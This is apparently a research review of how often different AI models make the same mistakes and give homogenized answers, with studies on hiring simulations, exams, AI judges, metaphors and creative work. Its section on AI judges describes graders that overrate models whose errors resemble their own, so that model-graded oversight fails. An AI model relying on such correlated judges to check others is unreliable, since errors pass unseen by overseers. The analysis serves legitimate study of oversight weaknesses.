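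Monoculture can also preserve the information that separate judges would provide, if the shared system is an ensemble of them. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates with firms using one shared score, separate scores, or a shared average of all the separate scores. The shared average found the best people, with separate scores close behind and the single score further back. The average did better because every hiring decision used all the scores, while firms with separate scores each used only their own. But the simulated errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, an average of ten scores would be worth only 1.6 independent ones, so the ensemble would be little better than the single score. The ensemble might also be too expensive, since someone would have to collect every recruiter's opinion of every candidate.

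Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection about exploration perhaps the most compelling. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options, such as two treatments, and one has a higher success rate. Everyone picks whichever has worked better so far. If the better treatment has a few early failures, people may abandon it and never find out that they were wrong. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, this happens more often when everyone shares one record of results than when separate groups keep their own records.

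Suppose a group has a 20 percent chance of settling permanently on the worse treatment. If everyone shares one record, that is also the chance that society never discovers the better one. With three separate groups, the combined records mislead only if all three settle on the worse treatment, which has a 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, chance of happening. In March's simulation, an organization similarly learned more when its members took longer to agree.

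The theorem concerns what someone could learn by comparing all the groups' records. Each group still has a 20 percent chance of being stuck, so patients are no better off until somebody makes the comparison and tells them. The theorem also assumes that nobody experiments. A shared system can avoid getting stuck if it sometimes tries the less favoured option, or if its users sometimes ignore its advice. Hedden and Raghavan point out that large online platforms already experiment in this way.

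In hiring, firms have to explore to some extent because they cannot all employ the same person. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this too, with 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Firms still hired better when they had separate information than when they all shared a single set of the same size. They hired best when they pooled all their separate information at the start.

### Advice and forecasting

People who ask an AI model for advice are usually not competing for a fixed number of places, so several of these results do not apply to them. If two patients ask the same model about a rash, both can follow its best suggestion, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox does not arise. The reassuring half of the hiring argument, that one person's bad luck is another's opportunity, does not apply either. Peng and Garg's result of a near-perfect market also does not apply, because it requires firms to compete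 for applicants as well as make independent errors.

The limit on losses under free choice was also proved for hiring, where a firm can profit by finding people its rivals have overlooked. Drug companies have a similar reason to differ, because only one can patent a given compound. But a patient who just wants the right answer gains nothing by consulting a different model from everyone else.

The averaging formula carries over, because it only requires people to estimate the same thing. So does the exploration theorem, since any number of people can choose the same treatment. Ensembles can help with advice too, as long as their members' errors are not too strongly correlated.

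Forecasting has its own version of the hiring paradox. Suppose a central bank averages the forecasts of ten economists, whose errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.2. Each economist can halve the variance of their own error by copying a shared model, so each has a reason to copy it. But when they all do, the variance of the average's error rises from 0.28 to 0.5. If the correlation had been 0.6 to begin with, the same switch would have lowered that variance from 0.64 to 0.5.

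In both cases the bank would also lose a warning. Economists who work separately give a range of forecasts, and a wide range suggests that the average could be well off. Once all ten copy the model, their forecasts are identical, and the bank may take their agreement as a reason for confidence.

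## How often do different AI models make the same mistakes?

If ten economists each consult a different AI model instead of all copying the same one, the benefit depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Several research groups have measured this overlap, mostly by giving many models the same exam questions and comparing their wrong answers.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three sets of data:

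- answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, mostly with ten options, from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face
- answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options, from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard
- ratings by 20 models of how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. They excluded other questions because counting every matching answer would mostly measure how much the models know. On Helm, the models matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picking. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm matched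 more often than chance.

A few pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22 percent of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Using one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

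The résumé ratings have no answer key, so the researchers rated 450 of the pairings by hand and counted the difference between each model's rating and the hand rating as the model's error. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is hard to interpret because mistakes in the hand ratings make the models' errors look correlated even if they are not. For example, if the person rating a résumé was too harsh, every model will look too generous.

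### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how each feature of a pair affected its agreement, holding the others constant. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The table shows the agreement that the regression predicts for models from different companies. In the Hugging Face column, the models also have different architectures.

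| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation below average | 39% | 52% |
| One above average, one below | 38% | 58% |
| Both average | 40% | 60% |
| Both one standard deviation above average | 45% | 74% |

On Helm, agreement rises steadily with accuracy. On Hugging Face it hardly changes until both models are better than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure, CAPA, which uses the probability a model gives each option as well as its top choice. A model that splits its probability 49 to 51 between two options is nearly identical to one that splits it 51 to 49, although their top choices differ.

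To calculate CAPA, imagine that each model draws its answer at random according to its probabilities. The observed agreement is how often two models would match. The expected agreement is how often they would match if they were independent, had the same accuracy as the real models, and found all the wrong options equally attractive. Then:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

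Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions. Independent models would both be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and would give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.013, so the expected agreement is about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28, where 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

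Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in the same group from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, the exam that Kim and colleagues obtained from Hugging Face.

CAPA could have produced this trend by itself, because models can score higher just by being more confident. For example, two identical models that always assign a probability of 0.4 to the right option and 0.2 to each of three wrong options score 0, because their observed and expected agreement are both 0.28. But Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they used only each model's top choice, so confidence does not explain it.

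Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when the models come from different companies. The studies are not fully independent, because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard. The HELM results are better support because they include commercial models and a different set of questions.

One likely cause is the training that teaches models to follow instructions, since developers may use similar data for it. Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, had a CAPA of 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it.

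Shared training data can also leave the same gap in every model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a small group of qualified applicants who are missing from the data. If they make up one in 1,000 people, a sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject them, even if it is accurate overall. Training again on the same sample doesn't help, but a sample of 5,000 lowers the chance of missing the group to 0.7 percent.

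### Models from 2026

Both 2025 studies tested models that are now old, but errors still overlap heavily in newer ones. Hossain and colleagues compared AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. They tested three recent commercial models from different companies, three of Google's Gemini models, and five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used RewardBench, a standard test for AI judges, and a second test made up of safety judgments.

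| Judges | RewardBench: accuracy | RewardBench: error correlation | Safety: accuracy | Safety: error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On RewardBench, the more accurate groups again had more similar errors. The safety results suggest that accuracy doesn't fully explain this similarity, because the three commercial models were only slightly more accurate than the others but their errors were far more correlated. These models may share a view of what is safe that differs from that of the people who labelled the data.

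Choosing models from different companies made little difference. On RewardBench, the commercial models had an average correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within the Gemini family. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation was 0.40 within a company and 0.38 across companies.

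Chen also found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or about 5 percent. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, every model would be expected to fail only about 2 percent. Wrong answer keys for only a few problems would produce this pattern.

Multiple-choice exams can hide questions that no model can answer, because with dozens of models and four options, at least one usually guesses correctly. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, and at least one model got each question right. Without the options, every model got the same 10 wrong. However, five AI judges marked the open answers, and if they shared a misconception, they could all have rejected a right answer.

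Models can also share large errors when they estimate numbers. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash estimated how strongly various factors affect an outcome, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. On the real datasets, part of this correlation seems to come from both models confusing a factor's overall relationship to the outcome with its effect when the other factors are held constant. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

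### Are the shared mistakes real?

Some of this agreement may have causes other than a shared weakness of the models. The answer key could be wrong and the models right, the models could choose the same tempting option that misleads people, or the questions they miss could be hard for anyone.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question on which all four models tested chose D, but the official answer is B. Either the models share a misconception or the answer key is wrong. Faulty questions are common. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, the exam on the Helm leaderboard. They estimated that 6.49 percent of MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong key or unclear wording. In virology, 57 percent of the questions they checked contained an error.

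Errors in an exam's answer key can also make accurate models look more alike. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and two pairs of models take it. Both models in each pair answer those 30 correctly, so they are marked wrong for giving the same answer. When both models in a pair are actually wrong, they pick the same option 45 percent of the time. The weaker pair is jointly marked wrong on 300 questions, so its measured agreement is about 51 percent. The stronger pair is jointly marked wrong on only 60, and its measured agreement is about 73 percent because half of those 60 come from the wrong keys.

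The same problem affects the 2026 results for AI judges. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10 percent of the labels, the error correlation among their ten open-weight judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges made many errors anyway. For judges that are 92 percent accurate, wrong labels on just 4 percent of items would produce a correlation of about 0.48 even if their real errors were independent, which is close to the 0.56 in the table.

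*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence that wrong answer keys are not the main reason models make the same mistakes. In the study, 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 with one another, by measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 percent.

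Tempting wrong options cannot explain that result either, because the models had no options to choose from. Such options may explain much of the agreement on multiple-choice exams. Kim and colleagues' chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally attractive. But if 70 percent of the people who get a question wrong choose one option, 20 percent another and 10 percent the last, two of them answering independently will match 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 percent of the time, not far below the 60 percent on Helm. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found that when models err, they tend to choose the wrong option that most often misleads students.

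Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how much agreement the tempting options would produce, and counted only agreement beyond that. Averaged over ten exams, the excess was 0.17 for pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for pairs with the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The effect is modest, but the method may understate it, because a blind spot shared by all 38 models would be counted as a tempting option and subtracted. A sample of people answering the same questions would give a better baseline.

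Question difficulty is the hardest explanation for shared errors to rule out. As models improve, they stop missing easy questions, so their remaining errors are concentrated on hard ones. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, but they counted a question as hard if few models answered it correctly, which would include questions that are easy for people but that most models misread. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the open-weight models' errors, and adjusting for it left the commercial models' average correlation on RewardBench almost unchanged, at 0.47. But the open-weight models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the commercial models' errors, so this adjustment could hardly have made much difference.

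It is well established that AI models share more errors than independent judges would. It is less certain that they share more as they improve, because wrong answer keys and hard questions would both make it look as if they did.

### AI judges that share errors with the models they grade

Developers often use one model to grade another because human grading is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested this practice by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

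For example, suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60. Both are right on 58 questions and give the same wrong answer on another 12. The judge marks all 70 matching answers as correct, so the weaker model scores 70 instead of 60. A stronger model is right on 90 questions, but it and the judge are both right on only 78 and give the same wrong answer on 6, so it scores 84. The judge's scores put the two models 14 points apart, when the real gap is 30.

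Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from up to 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score, controlling for the graded model's accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove similarity caused the higher scores, but the Qwen example shows how it could.

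A panel of judges is not a complete solution. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers by having ten judges vote on samples of 100 pairs. Wrongly treating all 1,000 votes in a sample as independent made one set appear significantly better in 79 percent of the samples. Treating each pair as a single observation lowered that figure to 52 percent. The problem varied by subject and almost disappeared in mathematics.

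Similarity also limits how much a model gains from training on another model's answers. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

### Simulated hiring

Kim and colleagues also used their résumé ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm ranked 60 applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all firms used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get none. When 20 firms each picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview.

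The result shows that having many models to choose from produces far less variety than independent rankings would. Variety fell a little further when all firms used models from one company, or when each used a company's latest model. The 20 percent figure does not measure error, because some applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, and 20 perfect recruiters would turn down the same 75 percent.

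Peng and Garg, who also worked on this study, had predicted that monoculture would help applicants in some ways, and the simulation results matched their prediction. In a version where each of 30 firms hired one person, when all firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better, and sending many applications gave less of an advantage. An applicant who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to be hired as one who applied to just one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

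Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of the latest models, even though the latest models gave more similar ratings than randomly chosen models did. In this simulation, the extra accuracy outweighed the lost variety.

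## How similar are AI models' answers to open-ended questions?

Unlike exam questions, requests for slogans, plans or ideas can have many acceptable answers. If different AI models all suggest nearly the same slogan, that is homogenization rather than correlated error, but it still matters to an organization that uses AI to find options it had not thought of.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests to chatbots that allow many good answers. They picked 100 of these and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. The paper reports on 25 of the models in detail.

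To compare the answers, they used an embedding model from OpenAI. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the lists were just (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Identical lists score 1. With OpenAI's embedding model, answers to two unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

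Jiang and colleagues compared every pair among a model's 50 answers to the same request and averaged the similarity. The average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, so a model usually gives similar answers when it gets the same request repeatedly. Between two different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

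The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Yulia Tsvetkov, one of its authors, said in *Allen School researchers earn NeurIPS Best Paper Award* (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026) that the results raise concerns about groupthink in AI systems, which could lead to correlated errors. But the study didn't measure groupthink, because the models never saw one another's answers, or correlated errors, because the requests had no wrong answers.

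### Is 0.8 a high score?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study lacks a proper baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject, some vocabulary and a rough length, so they will be more alike than answers to unrelated requests. A fairer comparison is with answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

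Jiang and colleagues shared the answers from 43 of their models, and Schaeffer and colleagues sorted these by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, they used software that groups nearby embeddings. For 15, they had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, read the answers and label the main idea in each.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
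| Same request, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 61% |

Jiang and colleagues got the 61 percent figure using a setting meant to make answers more varied. Their pairs of answers passed 0.8 similarity about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some real repetition remains. The ratio is rough because the 61 percent is for answers from a single model, while the pairs with different ideas can come from different models.

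Average similarity also doesn't show how many different ideas the answers contain. Suppose answers that share an idea have a similarity of 0.85 and answers with different ideas have a similarity of 0.70. If 40 of 50 answers use one idea and the other ten each use a different one, the average is about 0.80. Fifty looser rewordings of a single idea could have the same average, even though the first set contains eleven ideas and the second contains one.

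Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters in the original answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but 90.2 percent of the answers they shared compared time to a river and only 3.3 percent involved weaving. Those answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how similar the models' answers are overall.

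Jiang and colleagues make more cautious claims in the current version of their paper. In the caption of the time figure, they now describe "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional plot instead of two primary clusters. In another caption, they caution that the similarity of unrelated answers is only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. They had concluded that the remedy has to come from how developers train models, but now call training one part of a broader approach.

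Neither paper has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers but dropped it because they suspected that most of the answers came from AI. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish an Artificial Hivemind, but they don't claim that there isn't one. The newer models they tested repeated themselves about as much as the old ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model.

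### Longer texts look more alike

Embedding similarity can also change when the ideas have not. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. Average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 with the embedding model DeBERTa and from 0.45 to 0.61 with BGE, but hardly changed with mpnet.

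Random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.92 with DeBERTa, 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with mpnet. A score of 0.8 would therefore be unusually low with DeBERTa and very high with mpnet, so a threshold can't be interpreted without knowing which embedding model produced the scores.

Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit, but not liberals', became more alike after late 2022, about when ChatGPT came out. To test this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, regardless of month, topic or author. The replacements still reproduced 81 percent of the difference between the two groups. Conservatives' comments had stopped getting shorter in 2022, and the embeddings mostly reflected that change. On two technical question-and-answer sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT came out, which again looked like homogenization.

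This is a serious problem for claims that writing has become more alike over the years, but a less serious one for the Hivemind study, which compared answers to the same request at one time. Liu and Shu did not test OpenAI's embedding model, but they reviewed five other one-time comparisons that used commercial embeddings and judged none of them to be at risk.

### One-word answers from 105 models

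Researchers can avoid embeddings by asking models for a single word and counting exact matches. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) began with 44 models in July 2026 and had tested 105 by October. It ran up to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times on each model.

Oak made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, hammer 95 percent for tools and rose 92 percent for flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. The top answer made up 58 percent in the median category and only 23 percent for virtues, where it was honesty. When Parikh asked for any word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

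If three people each ask a different model to name a tree, there is about an 86 percent chance that all three get oak (0.95³). In an older survey of American students, 31 percent named oak first, so the chance that three students would all name it first is about 3 percent (0.31³).

Parikh uses that survey as the human baseline that the Hivemind study lacks. It dates from around 2004, so none of its answers could have come from a chatbot. In 18 of the 20 categories it covers, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. The most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers on average, compared with 36 percent of the students'. The models also almost never gave some answers that were common among the students. Fourteen percent of students named orange first when asked for a fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange.

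The comparison is inexact because the students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first one. Each model also answered eight times, which could inflate the concentration because a model tends to repeat itself. But when Parikh gave each model one vote, the top answer in the 14 categories with full human data still got 75 percent of the models' votes, compared with 34 percent of the students'. People who share a background can also give very similar answers. When asked to name a country, 66 percent of the students named the United States, making them more alike than the models in that category.

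An answer's popularity doesn't simply reflect how common the word is. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92 percent of the vegetable answers were "carrot" and under 1 percent were "potato". The one-word limit isn't the main cause either. When Parikh removed the limit, oak was still the top answer, at 95 percent, although the most common answer for painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

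Some models are much less conventional than others. Almost a third of the answers from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, were given by no other model, while 27 models never gave a unique answer. But models that don't give the most popular answer tend to give the same alternative. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 percent of the answers were mustard. Someone who switches to a less conventional model may therefore get the second most popular answer rather than a rare one.

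### Where the similarity comes from

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and the result is called a base model. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good responses. Developers then usually train it to prefer answers with higher ratings and to solve problems whose answers can be checked. The stages after pretraining are called post-training, and developers use them partly for alignment, which means making the model behave as they intend.

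Earlier work has most consistently identified post-training as the main cause of less varied output, according to *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026). *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues instead that models probably learn to favour certain answers in pretraining, and that later training only reveals or strengthens this tendency.

Fortier and colleagues gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to four open models, using versions saved after each stage of post-training. After instruction tuning, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and the later stages raised it only a little. This suggests that training on ratings is not the main cause of the similarity, but instruction tuning could be.

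They then instruction-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they planned to test. The tuned model still had a favourite image for most topics. When they added one example that used the favourite, that image rose to between 48 and 92 percent of answers, depending on the topic. When they instead added one odd example, which compared time to a sandwich, the model did not pick it up, and 48 percent of its answers still compared time to a river. The model started using the odd image only after they repeated it five to seven times.

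The final test used base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Given a plain sentence to finish, Llama compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, 87 percent of the answers compared time to a river.

These experiments are good evidence that instruction tuning can bring out existing preferences. They explain less well why different companies' models agree. With the same opening, two other base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, mostly compared time to a thief, although all three favoured a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language. Pretraining data may also have included chatbot conversations, as Fortier and colleagues suspect for Qwen3, so a base model that imitates a chatbot could be copying the effects of another model's post-training. The tuning experiments used only metaphors,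 on five topics, with one small model.

Parikh's results mostly support Fortier and colleagues. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the 105 models' most popular answer 23 percent of the time. This rose to 54 percent after instruction tuning and barely changed afterwards. But Parikh also checked how the base model ranked a short list of popular answers, usually about six. It already put the most popular one first in 68 percent of categories, and instruction tuning did not raise that figure. Tuning seems to have made the model give its top-ranked answers more often without much changing which answers it ranked highest.

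"Serendipity" is an exception. The base model never gave it in 199 tries, but after instruction tuning it was the top answer, at 14 percent. Later training stages then cut its share to 2 percent. Post-training can also make a model much less predictable. Two DeepSeek models share a base model, but one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while the other did so in only 7. Parikh attributes the difference to post-training.

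The two sides are partly answering different questions. Most of the answers a model favours seem to come from pretraining, while post-training largely determines how often it gives them. Peter and colleagues measure the loss of variety by comparing each tuned model with its base model. They acknowledge that this probably understates the narrowing, because the comparison cannot detect variety that pretraining had already removed.

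Shared training data is the most likely reason that models from different companies favour the same answers, though nobody has shown this directly. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that many leading models may draw on the same large collections of web text. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have trained on other models' output.

### Advice on business strategy

Similar advice matters more to a company than similar metaphors, because its competitors may be getting the same advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested models' advice in a study published in Harvard Business Review in March 2026. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, they put workplace dilemmas to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. In each, the model had to choose between two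 options, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to support them.

All seven models usually favoured the same option, whereas the researchers expected their choices to vary if they had based their advice on the details of each case. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. The researchers call this pattern "trendslop" and think the models respond to the associations words have in their training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated.

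Chance cannot explain this much agreement, since seven models choosing at random between two options would all agree only once in 64 times. But the dilemmas have no answer key, and the agreement could be justified if long-term growth was the better choice in most of the cases. Human consultants might lean the same way, and the researchers compare the models to a recent business school graduate who repeats whatever is popular. A more informative test would use pairs of cases that differ in one important fact, such as whether the company is about to run out of cash, and check whether the advice changes when it should.

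A shared preference can also be weak. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten reasonable answers, each reflecting the values of a different part of the world. Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, but on average only 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. A mild preference like this could look much stronger if the models had only two options.

Models do not all make the same mistakes about strategy either. *Generative AI Evaluation Strategic Decisions* compared AI and human expert rankings in two studies of 60 business models each. The AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined them, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'. That would not happen if every evaluation had the same bias. However, judging different proposals is easier than coming up with one that differs from everyone else's. *Can LLMs Be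 CEOs?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which leading models wrote coherent strategies but struggled to set a company apart from its competitors.

Advice that would help one business can fail when its competitors get the same advice. If three bakeries in a small town each ask a different model how to compete, all three models might recommend going upmarket. That might have worked for any one bakery, but if all three do it, they compete for the same few customers and none of them sells cheap bread.

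## Do people who use the same AI produce more similar work?

If three bakeries get the same advice, they become more alike only if their owners follow it. They can become similar in wording, ideas or judgments. For example, the owners might all describe their bread as "crafted with passion", all think of selling sourdough, or all conclude that the town can support another shop. Only the conclusion about the town can be plainly wrong, so shared judgments matter most for a comparison with groupthink. Most of the research, however, is about wording and ideas.

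### Experiments with stories and toys

Much of this research builds on an experiment that Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some writers worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea, and some could ask for up to five. About 88 percent of the writers who could get ideas asked for at least one. Another 600 people then rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI.

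Writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable the story was) than those working alone. Writers who had done badly on a creativity test gained the most and caught up with those who had done well.

Doshi and Hauser then used embeddings to measure how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 11 and 9 percent of that range. Stories written with access to AI ideas were also closer to the AI's suggestions. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI but the stories as a whole become less varied.

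Text length is unlikely to explain the result, since every writer had to produce eight sentences. Liu and Shu, who showed that length can badly distort embedding scores, re-examined this experiment and treat its effect as real. They also found that a common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales the rest, can reverse the effect. A study that uses this correction could therefore miss real homogenization.

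*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, reports a more dramatic result from another experiment, in which Lee and Chung had randomly assigned people to solve creative problems with or without ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea, and the reanalysis checked how much these ideas overlapped. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6 percent of the ideas from people with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 percent from people without it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* Several ChatGPT users gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

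The Mack Institute, where two of the three researchers work, presents the toy as a striking example in *New in Nature*, so the typical effect is probably smaller. It is also unclear how much thinking the participants did. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI at work, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warn that some experiments may measure "passive pasting", where people hand in the AI's output unchanged. If 50 people paste the same request into ChatGPT and submit the reply, the experiment mostly measures how often ChatGPT repeats itself.

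Everyone in these experiments also worked on the same task, usually with no information of their own to draw on. The effect could be smaller at work, where employees of two competing companies may get different product ideas from the same model if they each give it their own customers' complaints.

The effect could also be smaller with newer models. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared product ideas from models working alone with ideas from people. The models' ideas were less diverse, but recent models came closer to human variety than older ones did. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that newer models repeated themselves about as much as old ones on open-ended requests, so it is too early to assume that the problem is going away.

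### How large is the effect?

Two meta-analyses of such experiments found that people who use AI produce more similar work. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found an effect of −0.86 on the diversity of ideas. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) describes a small increase in similarity, which a conference paper on the same set of studies, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts at 0.33. The signs differ only because the first analysis measures diversity and the second measures similarity.

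Each number is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose work done without AI has an average similarity score of 50, with a standard deviation of 10. An effect of 0.33 would raise the average to 53.3, and an effect of 0.86 would raise it to 58.6. If the scores follow a bell curve, we can also work out how a typical piece done with AI would rank among pieces done without it.

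| Estimate | Size of effect | Pieces done without AI that are less typical of their group than the average piece done with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 50% |
| de Rooij and Biskjaer, 61 results | 0.33 | 63% |
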